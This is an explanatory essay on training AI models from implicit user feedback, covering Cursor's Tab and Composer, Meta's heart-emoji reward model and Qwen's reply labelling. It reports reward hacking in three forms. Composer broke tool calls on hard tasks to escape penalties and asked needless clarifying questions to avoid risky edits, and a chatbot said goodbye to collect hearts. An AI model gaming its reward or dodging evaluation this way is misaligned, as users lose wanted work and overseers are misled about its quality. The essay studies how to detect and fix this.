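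Very low predicted response rates cause another problem, since a reply from a viewer with a 0.1% chance of replying would count as much as 20 replies from viewers with a 2% chance. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore limit the weights, which makes the estimates more stable but leaves some bias. Dislikes and reports offer a partial check because viewers can give them without a questionnaire, and Yu and colleagues use them to test predictions for views that had no survey. But viewers also choose whether to give this feedback, so those who ignore every request for it may not appear in either measure.

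## A coding assistant trained on what users do with its edits

A coding assistant has more control over the feedback it learns from than a video platform, where viewers decide whether to give any. The assistant can write code, which the user may keep or delete, or it can ask a question, which gives the user nothing to delete. Cursor, a code editor that became Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026), found that a model trained on this kind of feedback can learn to avoid being judged.

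In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company trained its Composer model on live use in 2026. The system learns from implicit signals, without preference queries or an uncertainty trigger. They do not say whether a learned reward model or a set of fixed rules turns users' behaviour into reward.

### A model that learns when to stay silent

Cursor first used this method on Tab, a simpler model that predicts a developer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The developer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with three values: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

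0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab therefore gets a higher expected reward by showing no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both changes are relative and developers worked as before, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the benefit came from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected.

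Tab can reasonably show nothing, because an unwanted suggestion distracts the developer and a missing one only means some extra typing. But when Tab shows nothing, it gets no evidence of whether the developer would have accepted a suggestion. If it underestimates how often people would accept some kind of suggestion, it will rarely show that kind and so will rarely get the data needed to correct the estimate. The training method reduces this problem by making the model's choices partly random.

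### A new version every five hours

Composer does larger jobs, such as adding a feature across several files. Companies usually train such models in simulated coding environments, but a simulated user is much harder to build than a simulated computer. Cursor therefore adds training on real users, in a repeating cycle:

1. The company serves the current version, and the editor records how people respond to it.
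2. Software turns billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these interactions into reward signals.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights to earn more reward.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that it has not become worse in some unexpected way.
5. If the results are good, the company releases it and the cycle starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours. The speed matters because the method estimates how to improve a policy from that policy's own behaviour, and data from an older version can make the estimate wrong. The signal is noisy even with fresh data, so each update needs a large batch.

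Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and delay fell by 10.3%. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, explain that when the company tests the software around its models, it checks what fraction of the assistant's changes remain after fixed intervals. It also has a language model read the user's replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error report. The Composer figures may be based on slightly different definitions.

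Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. If 20% of replies were dissatisfied at first and the fall is relative, the new share would be 19.4%, or one fewer dissatisfied reply in every 160. The first two measures seem close to what the reward encourages, so they are weak evidence that the code improved. People may keep an edit because they never checked it, or delete a good one because their plans changed.

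Replies need interpretation too. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) used a language model to label more than 535,000 rounds of conversation between senior engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of user messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Engineers whose code worked usually moved on to the next request, so a rule that treats moving on as approval could change the reward for most replies. The labelling model separately recorded whether each complaint was fair, since users sometimes reject work that followed their instructions.

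### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to make an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks.

The broken call could become more probable without being rewarded. Each penalty for a failed attempt makes similar attempts less probable, and because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, the others become more probable. A broken call was never penalised, so it became more probable on the tasks that were hard for Composer. This is selection bias caused by the policy itself, because its behaviour determines which failures reach the training data.

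Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. This removes the incentive to break calls only if a broken call is penalised at least as heavily as a failed attempt. Suppose a successful attempt scores +1, a failed one −1 and a broken call −0.2. An attempt with success chance p has an expected reward of 2p − 1, which is below −0.2 whenever p is below 40%, so the model would still score higher on hard tasks by breaking the call.

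Discarding failures also hurt the Qwen Team's model, for a different reason. When training ignored every passage that users had complained about, the model's average score on three coding benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%, apparently because they still contained useful examples of code. A method that kept those passages but trained the model to avoid what users had rejected did better than ordinary training on all five benchmarks tested.

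Penalties are harder to apply in long tasks, where one bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise correction. Cursor inserts a hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and observes how it changes the model's output. It then trains the model to respond that way without the hint, for that turn only.

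### Questions that put off risky edits

In the second failure, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Jackson and colleagues want the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply.

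The company has not published the formula, but a simple invented one shows the problem. A good edit scores +1, a poor edit −1 and a question 0:

| Chance that the edit is good | Expected reward for editing | Reward for asking | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | 0 | Edit |
| 60% | +0.2 | 0 | Edit |
| 40% | −0.2 | 0 | Ask |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0 | Ask |

This is Tab's rule with a threshold of 50%. When Tab does nothing, the user is barely affected. A question from Composer takes the user's time and leaves the work undone, but it scores zero, with no penalty for either. The score is zero whether the answer would settle the matter or give the model no information, so the reward doesn't encourage good questions. If the edit still looks risky after the user replies, asking another question scores better than attempting the edit.

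The share of edits kept would not have exposed this. Suppose users make 100 requests, of which 70 are easy and 30 are risky, and they keep 90% of the easy edits and 40% of the risky ones. If the assistant attempts everything, users keep 75 of 100 edits. If it asks questions instead of making the risky edits, they keep 63 of 70. The share kept rises from 75% to 90%, but users get 12 fewer edits they wanted. Cursor found the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited, then modified the reward until the editing rate was stable. It does not say how it modified the reward.

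One possible repair is to charge for each question, as some of the assistants described earlier do, and also to count the edit that follows. With a charge of 0.1 and a 40% chance that an immediate edit is good, the rewards become:

| Move | If a question scores 0 | If it costs 0.1 and the later edit counts |
|---|---|---|
| Edit at once | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Ask, which raises the chance to 80%, then edit | 0 | +0.5 |
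| Ask something pointless, then edit | 0 | −0.3 |

The useful question is now the best choice and the pointless one the worst. However, the user might give up after a pointless question. If abandoned tasks score zero, the assistant then loses only 0.1, which is a better result than it gets from an immediate edit. The reward therefore has to treat an abandoned task as a failure too.

A policy should therefore not be able to control, without a penalty, the trigger that decides whether its answers are judged. Uncertainty triggers can have this problem too. Suppose a reward model sends unfamiliar answers to a person and gives them a neutral score until the person judges them. A policy whose ordinary answers score below neutral would then get more reward by writing something unfamiliar. A designer could let a separate component decide when to ask, but the policy often has the best information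 about what is unclear in a request. Letting the policy ask, but penalising it for each question, keeps that information in use.

### Hearts and farewells

The Qwen Team decided against training a reward model on user replies. They argued that it would reduce varied intentions to a fixed approximation, which a stronger policy would learn to exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta using the heart emoji that people can attach to a chatbot's message. They call this signal implicit, but users send hearts on purpose, so by the test of intent a heart is explicit feedback that people volunteer.

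About 0.1% of messages receive a heart. The reward model learned from a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, to predict the chance that a message would get one. Han and colleagues then trained a chatbot with this model alongside two others, which scored helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each:

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
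|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the two gains are roughly 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, and one person may send many.

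The last row shows reward hacking. People often send a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes in reply to a greeting, and the version with the highest weight sometimes repeated it turn after turn. Both heart-trained versions also ended about half as many messages with a follow-up question, because farewells attracted a reward. Composer had the opposite problem and asked too many questions, because asking avoided a penalty.

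Han and colleagues limited the damage by trying several weights and judged 0.1 a reasonable balance. In their experiment, each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts, so an answer to a prompt from a live chat could earn a high reward just for being appealing. They also propose rewarding hearts only when an answer scores well on helpfulness, which would require both models to score the same answer.

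Better uncertainty estimates would probably not have helped. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained for hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the live rate of hearts. The model also correctly predicted that the new versions would receive more hearts. The mistake was to treat hearts as a measure of what people wanted, and accurate, confident predictions of hearts do not correct that mistake.

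This also weakens Jackson and colleagues' argument for live training. They say that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report, provided the reward captures what users want. But the extra hearts came from real users. Han and colleagues noticed the farewells by reading the chatbot's messages, and Cursor caught the unnecessary questions by monitoring, while the reward alone would have shown an improvement in both cases.

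### What independent questions could detect

Neither system asks users separate questions as a check. Such a check would be independent if the policy did not influence who was asked and the answers were not used in its reward. Like the random questionnaires on video platforms, these questions could reach people whose behaviour is misleading.

Composer's logs can show that editing has fallen but not whether users welcome this, since their requests may have become more ambiguous. The company could ask a random sample of users who had just received a clarifying question whether it was necessary. If the share answering "no" rose from 10% to 30%, a hundred answers from before and a hundred from after would be enough to show a real change. The chatbot's users could be asked whether they had finished when it said goodbye.

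Rare behaviour is harder to find. Even in the version with the highest weight, only 2.8% of messages contained "bye". A thousand questions about randomly chosen messages would include about 28 about messages with that word. If 2% of people replied, as on some video platforms, the designer would expect less than one answer about a farewell. Asking specifically about farewells would solve this, but the designer would need to already suspect that they were a problem.

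Users also cannot report faults they have not noticed. Someone who keeps an edit with a hidden security flaw will probably say they are satisfied with it. Han and colleagues found their reward model poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. A questionnaire would have the same problem, because a reader who believes a false answer would rate it highly. Finding such faults takes software tests, expert review or asking the user some weeks later, once the code has had time to fail.
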